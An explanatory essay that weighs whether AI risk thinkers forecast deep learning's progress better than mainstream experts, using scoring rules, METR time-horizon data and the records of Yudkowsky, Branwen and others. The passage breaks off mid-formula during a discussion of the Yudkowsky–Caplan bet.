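# Did AI risk thinkers forecast deep learning progress better than mainstream experts?

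## What the claim says and how forecasts can be compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) improved much faster in the 2010s and 2020s than most people who studied it had expected. Nearly all of the improvement came from deep learning, a method in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Some years before deep learning's large successes, a few philosophers, programmers and researchers began arguing publicly that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. Supporters of this group, known as the AI risk community, often say that it also foresaw deep learning's rise while mainstream experts did not. Critics answer that the community made many wrong forecasts, some too early and some too late, that its older writings describe a different sort of machine, and that other people foresaw deep learning's rise at least as well.

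The argument matters in practice because nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe in advance. People who must decide how much to trust such a forecast therefore look at what the same forecasters predicted about questions that have since been resolved.

### Three versions of the claim

The mildest version of the claim is that members of the community were open to the possibility that AI might soon matter a great deal, when most academics, officials and investors gave it no thought. They didn't have to give dates or probabilities to be open in this sense. Someone who gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance within thirty years would qualify.

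A stronger version is that members of the community gave better probabilities and dates for AI milestones than mainstream experts did. The strongest is that the rest of us should therefore give extra weight to what members say about AI now. Dylan Matthews makes all three claims in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026).

Evidence for one version of the claim may give little support to another. A writer who expected thinking machines by 2005 was as open to the idea as anybody, but was badly wrong. Accurate forecasts justify deferring to the forecaster on other questions only as far as the skill carries over to them. It is an open question whether someone who predicts AI systems' test scores well can also predict whether those systems will escape human control.

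The share of successful forecasters who were worried about AI risk is also different from the share of worried people who forecast successfully. Richard Ngo (2023), an AI researcher, wrote that very few people predicted progress anywhere near this fast, but that many of those who did also think AI may threaten human existence within decades. His statement concerns only the first share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 worried people and 10 of 10,000 unworried researchers predicted the speed of progress. Two thirds of the successful forecasters would then be worried, and the worried group's success rate would be twenty times higher. But 98 percent of the worried people would still have failed to predict it, so trusting one of them at random would have helped very little.

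### The groups

Four groups come up often in the dispute: writers on AI risk, AI researchers in universities and companies, the founders of laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI, and superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The groups overlap, and much depends on whether the founders count as AI risk thinkers or mainstream experts.

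Existing studies define the two sides differently. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together eleven "AI skeptics", nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject, with a group of "AI concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, and people in the wider effective altruism movement had referred the concerned experts to FRI. Both sides therefore included people labeled as experts. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), describes today's community as a small world of nonprofits whose premises remain hotly contested, a definition that leaves out most of the people who built the technology.

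### What there was to foresee

Deep learning uses neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of many layers of simple units. A network's parameters are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. Training consists of showing the network an example, measuring its error, adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeating the process many times. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a network ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs a hundred times the compute.

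A scaling law is a measured regularity in how the error falls as networks, data and compute grow. In its simplest form,

L = a · C^(−b)

where L is the network's error at prediction, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about 11 percent. The gain per dollar is small, but it is predictable, and that lets a laboratory estimate how well a very expensive network will predict text before paying for it.

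The scaling hypothesis goes much further than a scaling law, holding that larger networks, with more data and more compute, will become generally capable without major new ideas. A scaling law does not imply this, since the formula does not specify which abilities appear at which level of error. A researcher could accept every measured curve and still expect the method to stall short of reasoning or planning. Ngo attributes progress in the decade to 2023 mainly to scaling up a handful of fairly simple algorithms, a view that favours the hypothesis. A person could have forecast that AI would come soon without forecasting that scaling would produce it.

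A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary of November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that people have different milestones in mind when they use the word. They also report different kinds of date. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in 2030, 25 percent in 2035, 25 percent in 2045 and 20 percent in 2100. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2030. Her median, the year by which the chance of arrival reaches one half, is 2035. Her mean, the average of the dates weighted by their probabilities, is 2049. Someone who compares her mode with another person's median may see a disagreement that doesn't exist. The mean is also undefined if she gives any chance to human-level AI never arriving, whereas the median is still defined as long as that chance is below one half.

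Surveys mostly report medians. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for instance, reports that the AI researchers newly surveyed in 2019 gave an aggregate 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Readers can't work out from that figure alone how much probability the researchers gave to it arriving by 2030, and the early part of the distribution matters most for judging who foresaw rapid progress.

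### Scoring a forecast

Scoring rules measure how good a set of probability forecasts was. They are useful because a single yes-or-no outcome cannot refute a forecast of, for example, 70 percent. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It is at most zero, and higher is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability of "yes" and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. It is usually averaged over all questions, and lower is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

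Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70 percent likely and reports a probability of q expects a Brier score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when q is 0.7.

The likelihood ratio compares two forecasters directly. It divides the probability one of them gave to what happened by the probability the other gave.

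Suppose Anna and Bruno each forecast three events a year ahead: an AI model passes a certain law exam, an AI model wins a certain programming contest, and driverless taxis run in ten named cities. Anna expects fast progress, while Bruno is more doubtful. The first two events happen and the third does not.

| | Law exam (yes) | Contest (yes) | Taxis (no) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's probability of "yes" | 80% | 70% | 98% | |
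| Bruno's probability of "yes" | 40% | 20% | 60% | |
| Anna's log score | −0.22 | −0.36 | −3.91 | −4.49 (sum) |
| Bruno's log score | −0.92 | −1.61 | −0.92 | −3.44 (sum) |
| Anna's Brier score | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.36 (average) |
| Bruno's Brier score | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.45 (average) |
| Likelihood ratio, Anna to Bruno | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 (product) |

Anna has the better Brier score, but Bruno has the better log score because of the taxi question. Anna gave only a 2 percent probability to what happened, and the log score penalises such a near-certain mistake far more heavily than the Brier score does. The textbook chapter *Scoring Rules* notes that this sensitivity to small probabilities can be good or bad, depending on what one wants to reward. The likelihood ratio always ranks the forecasters in the same order as the log score, because its logarithm is the difference between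 their log scores. Here it favours Bruno by about 2.9 to 1. Without the taxi question it favours Anna by 7 to 1, so whoever chooses the questions can strongly influence the verdict.

Both of them did badly. A person who answered 50 percent to everything would have beaten them on either rule, with a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −2.08. That baseline is also useful for judging real scores. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Patrick Levermore (2023) gave AI researchers' median forecasts on narrow tasks a Brier score of 0.21, though another copy of the analysis has 0.19. Both figures are slightly better than the baseline.

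Multiplying likelihood ratios treats the questions as independent, but the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated. One unexpectedly good training method can settle five of them in a single year, and getting all five right is then weaker evidence of forecasting skill than five independent successes would be.

### How far AI has come

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI capability has no agreed scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature. The claim that "progress was fast" therefore cannot be scored as it stands. The usual substitute is a set of narrower measures.

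The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR mostly pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended.

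On this measure Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, stood at about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above sixteen hours. On 20 November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months.

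We can be more confident in the trend than in any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A forty-hour horizon could then be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

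Benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems, show the same pace. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems that METR released in November 2024, human experts' work is scored at 1. The research institute Epoch AI reports that the best AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, though the later figure covers only five of the seven problems. Over the same year, the best score rose from 35 to 82 percent on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, and from 2 to about 41 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

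Investment has grown on a similar scale. Matthews says spending on AI infrastructure is on track to reach $650 to $700 billion in 2026. Training new models accounts for only part of that, since the same data centres also run models for customers.

Results on ordinary work are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that its agents succeeded on 46 percent of its own research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam requires 80 percent reliability and finds that the time horizon on real tasks falls to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and about nine at Google. Models are also weak at judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon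 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who predicted high test scores and one who predicted limited usefulness at work could therefore both think 2026 had proved them right.

### Which forecasts have an answer

Most of the famous forecasts give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans can do. People disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The answer depends on how much work "most" covers, how reliable the AI must be, and whether tests count as work. High-level machine intelligence is a stricter milestone that requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the evidence above, nobody has built that.

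So these forecasts are mostly unresolved, including the newest ones. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as saying in November 2026 that a runaway acceleration of AI seems likely to happen in 2027 after all. That forecast can't count for or against him yet.

Waiting provides a little evidence about which forecast is better. If one forecaster gave high-level machine intelligence a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and another gave it 5 percent, its absence favours the second by 0.95 to 0.70, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. If both had thought arrival by then unlikely, its absence would hardly distinguish their forecasts.

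Scoring therefore has to rely on intermediate forecasts, such as a benchmark score at the end of a named year. Even these can be hard to score. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, predicted the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80 percent chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. A time horizon of a working week in November would be near the top of her range with a month to go, but METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so a judge would have to decide whether results on the new tasks can be used to score the original forecast.

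Success on intermediate questions also doesn't settle who is right about the distant ones. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this can happen because two people may expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean for general ability. If that is their only disagreement, the likelihood ratio between them will stay at 1 no matter how many benchmarks resolve.

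## The case that the AI risk community saw it coming

Supporters of the AI risk community rest little of their case on scored forecasts. They point mostly to people who took advanced AI seriously when it was embarrassing to do so and who staked their careers on it. Pieced together from several writers, the argument at its strongest runs like this:

1. By 2015 members of the community were saying publicly that AI might soon matter enormously, and some were building careers on that belief.
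2. Most computer scientists, companies and governments gave the possibility no serious thought, and many experts ridiculed it.
3. AI then improved far faster than those experts and institutions had expected, mainly because larger neural networks with more compute kept getting better.
4. Members of the community reached their view by sound reasoning and not by luck.
5. People who reasoned well about AI's progress will probably reason well about what comes next, including how dangerous it will be.

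Therefore the rest of us should give the community's present forecasts much more weight than we gave its forecasts in 2015.

### A critic changes his mind

Matthews was at first a critic of the AI risk community. In the summer of 2015, as a journalist at Vox, he went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, Matthews (2015) complained that a movement once devoted mostly to global poverty was turning to computer science research meant to prevent an AI apocalypse. The article is useful evidence because he wrote it at the time and, as a critic, had no reason to make the community look farsighted.

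Matthews objected that the technology didn't exist, and he also objected to the arithmetic used to justify working on AI risk. Attendees told him that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk outweighed global poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. On that reasoning, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^30 would save 10^22 lives on average. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reprints his reply that the same logic could defend just about anything. Progress since then has answered the first objection but not the second. Supporters now need the arithmetic less, because someone who gives human-level AI an even chance within decades isn't arguing from a tiny probability.

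Defenders of the community objected immediately. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* faulted the article's facts and background research. Eleven years later, in an April 2026 essay, Matthews called it extremely obvious that he had been wrong and traced the error to two habits of thought.

Matthews had assumed that if AI were a real danger, computer scientists would issue joint statements, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would prepare for a shock. None of that was happening, so he concluded that there was little to worry about. He now thinks mainstream institutions predict badly, or have little incentive to try. He also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He could think about self-driving cars, because companies were already testing them, but a machine smarter than a human required too many leaps of imagination. In mid-2015 nobody had invented the transformer,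 the network design behind today's language models, so the case for powerful AI had to rest on abstract reasoning and extrapolation. Matthews still considers such reasoning risky, and cites the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, who he says went badly wrong by relying on it.

He writes that the people he met in 2015 were all open to the idea that AI could prove hugely important and would probably improve quite quickly. He doesn't claim that they shared a forecast, and they disagreed about the dangers then and still do. His is the mildest version of the claim that the community saw AI progress coming, and it is hard to dispute.

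Matthews nevertheless says he now trusts "this specific community of people" much more, though he calls this a blunt heuristic. He cites the forecasts for 2025 by Cotra and Peter Wildeford, which he considers very accurate apart from underestimates of AI companies' revenue, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness*, which projected less AI investment for 2026 than companies are now making. These forecasts are weak evidence about who saw deep learning coming, because all three people wrote in 2024, when AI's rapid progress was already obvious to anyone who followed the field. Matthews also remains extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30 percent a year, but no longer dismisses them outright.

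Matthews discloses that he works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of work on AI risk. His employer therefore has a stake in the reputation of the people he praises. That is a reason to check his examples, but it doesn't make them false.

Other people have made similar concessions. A commenter under Matthews's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum had thought AI "a nothingburger" and now thinks the community was right about its progress, if anything too pessimistic. The commenter says whether the community has done much about the risk is a different debate, and another person in the thread doubts that it has. henryaj had been in the effective altruism movement since about 2013, but recalls in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that the idea of a superintelligent machine taking over felt fanciful in 2015.

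Some admirers extend the claim beyond AI. 34th Street (2026) credits longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, with "prescient conclusions" about pandemics because they had identified biosecurity as a serious existential risk by 2014. But epidemiologists had been warning of pandemics for decades, so this example doesn't show the community spotting a danger that the relevant experts had missed, which would have suggested a general skill at finding neglected dangers.

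### How experts could have missed it

The argument is more convincing if there is some reason to expect experts to be wrong about their own field. Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to give one in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, which announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). He wanted to persuade people to start working on AGI safety without waiting for a clear sign that AGI was near.

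The title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. A student sitting alone reacted 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people's fear of looking foolish, and says a fire alarm helps because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would serve as a fire alarm for AI.

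Yudkowsky then argues that experts often think an invention is decades away when it is almost finished. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky says people judge the distance to an invention by how hard it feels with the tools they have, and it can feel just as hard two years from success as fifty, especially to anyone outside the leading project.

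Yudkowsky's example from AI comes from a conference panel at which most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve. Programs were then getting 50 to 60 percent of these right, and the researcher was confident they would not reach 80 or 90 percent in two years. Within months a new method reached about 70 percent.

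The story is weak evidence because the forecast about Winograd schemas had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote. He admits this, and says his point was the silence. He argues that if researchers can't say what will be impossible in two years, they have no basis for confidence about what will be impossible in ten. That is an equally good argument against confident long timelines and confident short ones. His historical examples are weak too, because he chose Wright and Fermi for being wrong. He concedes that other people said "decades" when the invention was decades away.

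Yudkowsky also writes that neither he nor anybody else can predict when AGI will arrive. The essay therefore supports keeping an open mind, but it undercuts the idea that the community could predict the date more accurately. It also does not show that he expected deep learning to go as far as it did. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had persuaded him that computers could match human learning more easily than he had thought.

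### Yudkowsky's tally

In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, another researcher who worries about AI risk, Yudkowsky made larger claims for himself. He said that events had favored his views over those of the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in an earlier debate about how suddenly AI would take off, and that his early judgement of AGI's importance had held up better than that of effective altruists outside his circle. He could think of only two other people who had made correct bold predictions about AI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had predicted that deep learning would work at all and that he could use it to master Go. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had predicted that simply making networks bigger would keep working and would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020.

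The predictions about deep learning in this tally came from two people who were building deep learning systems. Yudkowsky's own entries concern the importance of AGI and how it would arrive. He gave no probabilities, and one participant in the discussion objected that predictions this loose leave too much room for interpretation to count as a track record. Another replied that critics readily accept equally loose evidence when it makes Yudkowsky look bad, and both complaints are fair. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable trend and said he expected Yudkowsky's timelines to prove too short.

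Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel makes a narrower case for Yudkowsky on LessWrong, a forum where much of the community discusses its ideas. He argues that after deep learning's rapid progress, a calm observer should have given AGI within fifty years more than a 10 percent chance. Academics and other experts almost universally ridiculed or ignored that possibility, and he admits that he didn't take it seriously himself until about 2018. He thinks Yudkowsky deserves a great deal of credit for taking it seriously long before deep learning took off.

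He measures this credit in "Bayes points", which suggests a likelihood ratio. If Yudkowsky had given AGI within fifty years a 60 percent chance and a typical expert had given it 6 percent, its arrival within that time would favour Yudkowsky's forecast by ten to one. Fast progress makes that result more likely, but the forecast hasn't resolved yet.

Gietelink Oldenziel also separates expecting AGI within a lifetime from foreseeing how fast AI would progress in the past few years. He knows of only two people who foresaw that speed far in advance, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder. Yet he thinks he would have been right to give their forecasts little credence at the time, because dozens of other people made equally confident forecasts and were wrong. With so many failed forecasts, a correct one is not proof of skill.

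One participant in the discussion of his post remembered that in 2016 he gave about a 20 percent chance that scaling alone could produce AGI. He recalled strong social pressure from academic colleagues against even that estimate. This is one person's memory, but it fits Yudkowsky's account of experts who were afraid of looking foolish.

### Branwen and the scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen came much closer to describing how progress would happen. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) responded to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so. Branwen dates the essay to 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI's researchers posted the GPT-3 paper, but he was still adding to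 it in October.

Branwen uses bits, a measure of how uncertain a predictor is about the next character, to explain why predicting text might lead to intelligence. Blind guessing leaves 8 bits of uncertainty per character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, and learning whole words to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Humans reach about 0.7. To close the remaining gap, a network must get rare and difficult things right, such as whether ice cream put in a freezer will melt or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. Branwen concludes that a network that predicted text as well as a person would have had to learn to reason.

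He had never found this argument convincing by itself. The necessary text might not exist, or a network might go on memorising facts forever without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because its error kept falling along the expected curve. He used the scaling law

L = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

with compute measured in days of running at 10^15 operations per second. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives an error of 1.73. A thousand times more compute would give 1.24. Branwen asked what new abilities such an improvement would bring, and answered that he didn't know and knew of nobody who did.

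He predicted that scaling would continue, and thought that networks with trillions of parameters were already affordable at perhaps $10 million to $100 million each. He also named the laboratories that he believed disagreed. In his view, DeepMind thought that AGI would require inventing the right algorithms piece by piece, which would probably take another decade or two. Google Brain, Google's other large AI laboratory at the time, was too focused on practical products, and Facebook's laboratory and most others were uninterested. He inferred much of this from what the laboratories built and what researchers wrote on Twitter. His account seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's tally, which counts the head of DeepMind among the few who got things right. But the two are compatible if they concern different predictions, since someone could be early in believing that neural networks would work and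 late in believing that size was nearly all they needed.

Branwen was right that scaling would continue but wrong about how his opponents in the argument would respond. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' approach, let alone start an arms race. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Branwen 2022) already reported that DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority. The essay also made forecasts for 2023 and 2024, which he later graded himself. He did well on music generation and on neural networks taking over the analysis of data in tables. By his own account, his most important mistake was predicting that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models, which they then did in a panicked response to ChatGPT.

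He is also a poor example of the community foreseeing scaling, because he says that GPT-3 surprised him and that he had been highly sceptical of scaling in the 2000s. The people he credits with foreseeing it are Moravec, Legg, Amodei, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Ilya Sutskever, all of whom worked on AI or robotics. He knew of nobody who had made a numerical forecast of when it would happen.

Some experts also agreed that they had failed to foresee deep learning's progress. In *On being wrong about AI*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson describes how he was sceptical at first, changed his mind during the pandemic once he saw the evidence, and took a job at OpenAI working on AI safety.

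### Careers and money as evidence

Giving up a salary or spending money shows that a belief is sincere in a way that talk alone does not. Yudkowsky notes that people who loudly predict a win for their city's team often back down when someone asks them to bet. He saw something similar among MIRI's early supporters, many of whom planned to donate "next year" and still had the same plan a year later.

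Matthews gives three examples from the 2015 conference. Chris Olah, then at Google, more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks and later co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, now shapes the personality of Anthropic's Claude models. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, founded Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Matthews adds that Askell and Shlegeris were not yet working on AI safety full time in 2015, so they made their largest bets somewhat later than his story might suggest.

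A career bet is weaker evidence of someone's probabilities than it seems. Suppose a woman thinks that working on AI would do a hundred times as much good as her next best option if powerful AI arrives soon, and none otherwise. She should switch if she thinks the chance of its early arrival is above 1 percent. Her switch shows that she took the possibility seriously, but not whether she thought it was 2 percent or 80 percent likely. This matters particularly for effective altruists, because some of them told Matthews in 2015 that tiny probabilities were enough.

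Companies' bets raise the same difficulty. Branwen says OpenAI bet its future on scaling and created a for-profit arm to raise the money. But he points out that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind by using DeepMind's own methods, so it had little to lose. The bet was rational even if its leaders were far from certain that scaling would work.

Successful bets are also easier to remember. Matthews names three people who did very well, but a fair count would include everyone at the conference who changed careers because of AI. The rewards can also be large enough to attract people for other reasons. Another commenter on his essay, citing someone else's figures, estimated that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away about $37.8 billion.

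Finally, another commenter suggests that early AI safety advocates may have helped bring about what they predicted, by introducing DeepMind's founders to one another and encouraging the creation of OpenAI, which started the race to build advanced AI sooner. If so, they were partly forecasting the results of their own plans. Knowing those plans would have helped them forecast, but being right about them is poor evidence that they can predict what other developers will do.

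### Which premises are secure

People worried about AI risk took powerful AI seriously by 2015, and Matthews's hostile article is among the best evidence that they did. The career changes and the rapid progress that followed are also documented.

It is less clear how completely everyone else dismissed the idea. Governments and insurers may have ignored it, but that does not mean they forecast that AI would fail. Yudkowsky himself cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans within 44 years. Other researchers, whom the survey asked about automating all occupations, gave a 50 percent chance within 121 years. Both timelines were long, but neither group predicted that it would never happen, and the gap between their answers suggests that the researchers had no settled view.

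The claim that the community reasoned its way to the right answer is disputed. Its members had good arguments for keeping an open mind, and some of them set these out in essays. But the more specific insight that bigger networks would keep improving came largely from people who were building AI, so the community can be credited with it only if those people count as members. It is even more doubtful that skill at predicting progress extends to predicting danger, because nearly every success that supporters cite concerns what AI can do or how much companies will spend on it.

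## The case that the community's record is mixed

Supporters naturally chose successes as their examples in the case for the community. A critic can ask what else its leading members predicted with the same confidence. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, did this for Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel takes the danger seriously himself. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He had thought poorly of Yudkowsky's forecasting record for some years, but wrote about it publicly only after Yudkowsky published an essay treating human extinction by AI as virtually certain. The essay contained little argument but had a large effect on readers, which Garfinkel took as a sign that they were trusting Yudkowsky's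 judgement.

His findings support a serious argument against giving Yudkowsky much credit for predicting AI progress. Since his late teens, Yudkowsky has repeatedly been confident that some technology would soon transform the world or end it, and the forecasts old enough to check were wrong. Anyone who keeps predicting a revolution will look prescient when one comes. If he would have said "soon" whether or not AI was about to improve, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his forecast was no evidence either way. The fact that many others came to agree with him adds little if they agreed because they trusted him.

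### Nanotechnology by 2010

In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, to arrive suddenly, and he guessed it would come "no later than 2010". He believed that Eric Drexler, the engineer who made the idea famous, was then suggesting 2013. Laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and position single atoms with microscopic probes, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that such machines were close. He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain and could destroy the planet. Nobody has built such machines, and Garfinkel counts the forecast as a clear miss.

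In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky proposed an institute that would build a smarter-than-human AI, an event he called the Singularity, before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. He set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005. He described this as the probable deadline for winning the race, not the most likely date, and wrote that both technologies might well develop more slowly. The plan was therefore not a forecast of AI by 2010, although he made a similar forecast soon afterwards.

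### Superhuman AI by 2020

Garfinkel quotes a 2001 claim that the AI Yudkowsky's small team was planning would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". In a mailing-list message that October, *Re: Posthuman Politics* (2001), Yudkowsky gave similar dates, describing his estimate as a curve that peaked in 2008–2010 and fell below 5 percent at 2005 and 2020. He assumed that no nuclear war or similar disaster intervened, and that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, existed to do the work. Three months later, in *Re: When Singularity?* (2002), he again gave 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 as the more likely period.

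How badly this forecast scores depends on what he meant by the curve. If he meant that the Singularity had less than a 5 percent chance of coming after 2020, his log score is worse than −3.0, and a person who gave that outcome a 50 percent chance assigned it more than ten times the probability he did. If he meant that the chance in any single year had dropped below 5 percent by 2020, he could still have given the later years a fair amount of probability in total, and the forecast scores less badly.

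Not everyone shared his dates, even on that mailing list. The man he was replying to expected the Singularity in 2006 but said most "mainstream" projections fell between 2020 and 2050, and another participant thought it would take about fifty years.

The institute also planned a programming language called Flare as a tool for building AI. In its 2001 documentation, Yudkowsky or a colleague wrote that "Flare is really good" and promised that people would use it to solve problems they could not realistically solve in any other language. No important AI system uses Flare. Garfinkel says he hasn't evaluated the language, but he thinks the documentation greatly overstated its usefulness.

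Flare also suggests how Yudkowsky thought AI would come about. In *The Plan to Singularity* he wrote that a mind would take a tremendous amount of brilliant, original code. He rejected the idea that a mind was "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", a phrase that comes close to describing the scaling hypothesis. He did allow for brute force, but as an emergency measure in case nanotechnology came first and made vastly more powerful computers possible.

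### Do early mistakes count?

Garfinkel notes twice that Yudkowsky was about twenty in 1999, and grants that using such an old example might be unfair. Some of Garfinkel's readers objected more strongly. One put the nanotechnology forecast in the same class as a dumb high school essay, and another said Yudkowsky had disowned his pre-2002 views dozens of times.

Garfinkel replied that the old belief was more serious than a foolish school essay, because Yudkowsky had founded an organisation and spent years of his working life on it. He also thought it was strikingly similar to the new belief, since both times Yudkowsky disagreed with most people in thinking that an emerging technology would probably kill everyone soon. Garfinkel recalled that Yudkowsky's disavowals dealt mainly with how long he had taken to see the danger in building AI, not with his record of wrong predictions about timing.

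Another reason Garfinkel used old examples is that they are easier to judge. It takes decades to find out whether someone was right about the path to a transformative technology. But this means the long-range forecasts we can score are the ones people made when they were youngest, and judging by those makes anyone who has learned from experience look worse than they deserve.

There is some evidence that Yudkowsky learned from his early forecasts. In 2001 he drew probability curves for the Singularity, but in his 2017 fire alarm essay he said that nobody, himself included, could predict the date. The later position is wiser, but it leaves few predictions to score. His defenders can set aside the early forecasts as immature, but they can't point to later dates that proved accurate.

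### The bet on the end of the world

The nearest thing to a later date is a bet that Yudkowsky made in January 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan, who found his fears fanciful. Caplan paid him $100 in advance, because Yudkowsky could not collect any winnings after the end of the world. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then.

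It is tempting to read this as an even-odds forecast of extinction by 2030, but the interest rate matters. Money that grows by 5.5 percent a year after inflation doubles in thirteen years, so Caplan regarded the deal primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent. On financial grounds alone, Yudkowsky should accept if

200 · (1 − p) / (1 + r)^13 < 100

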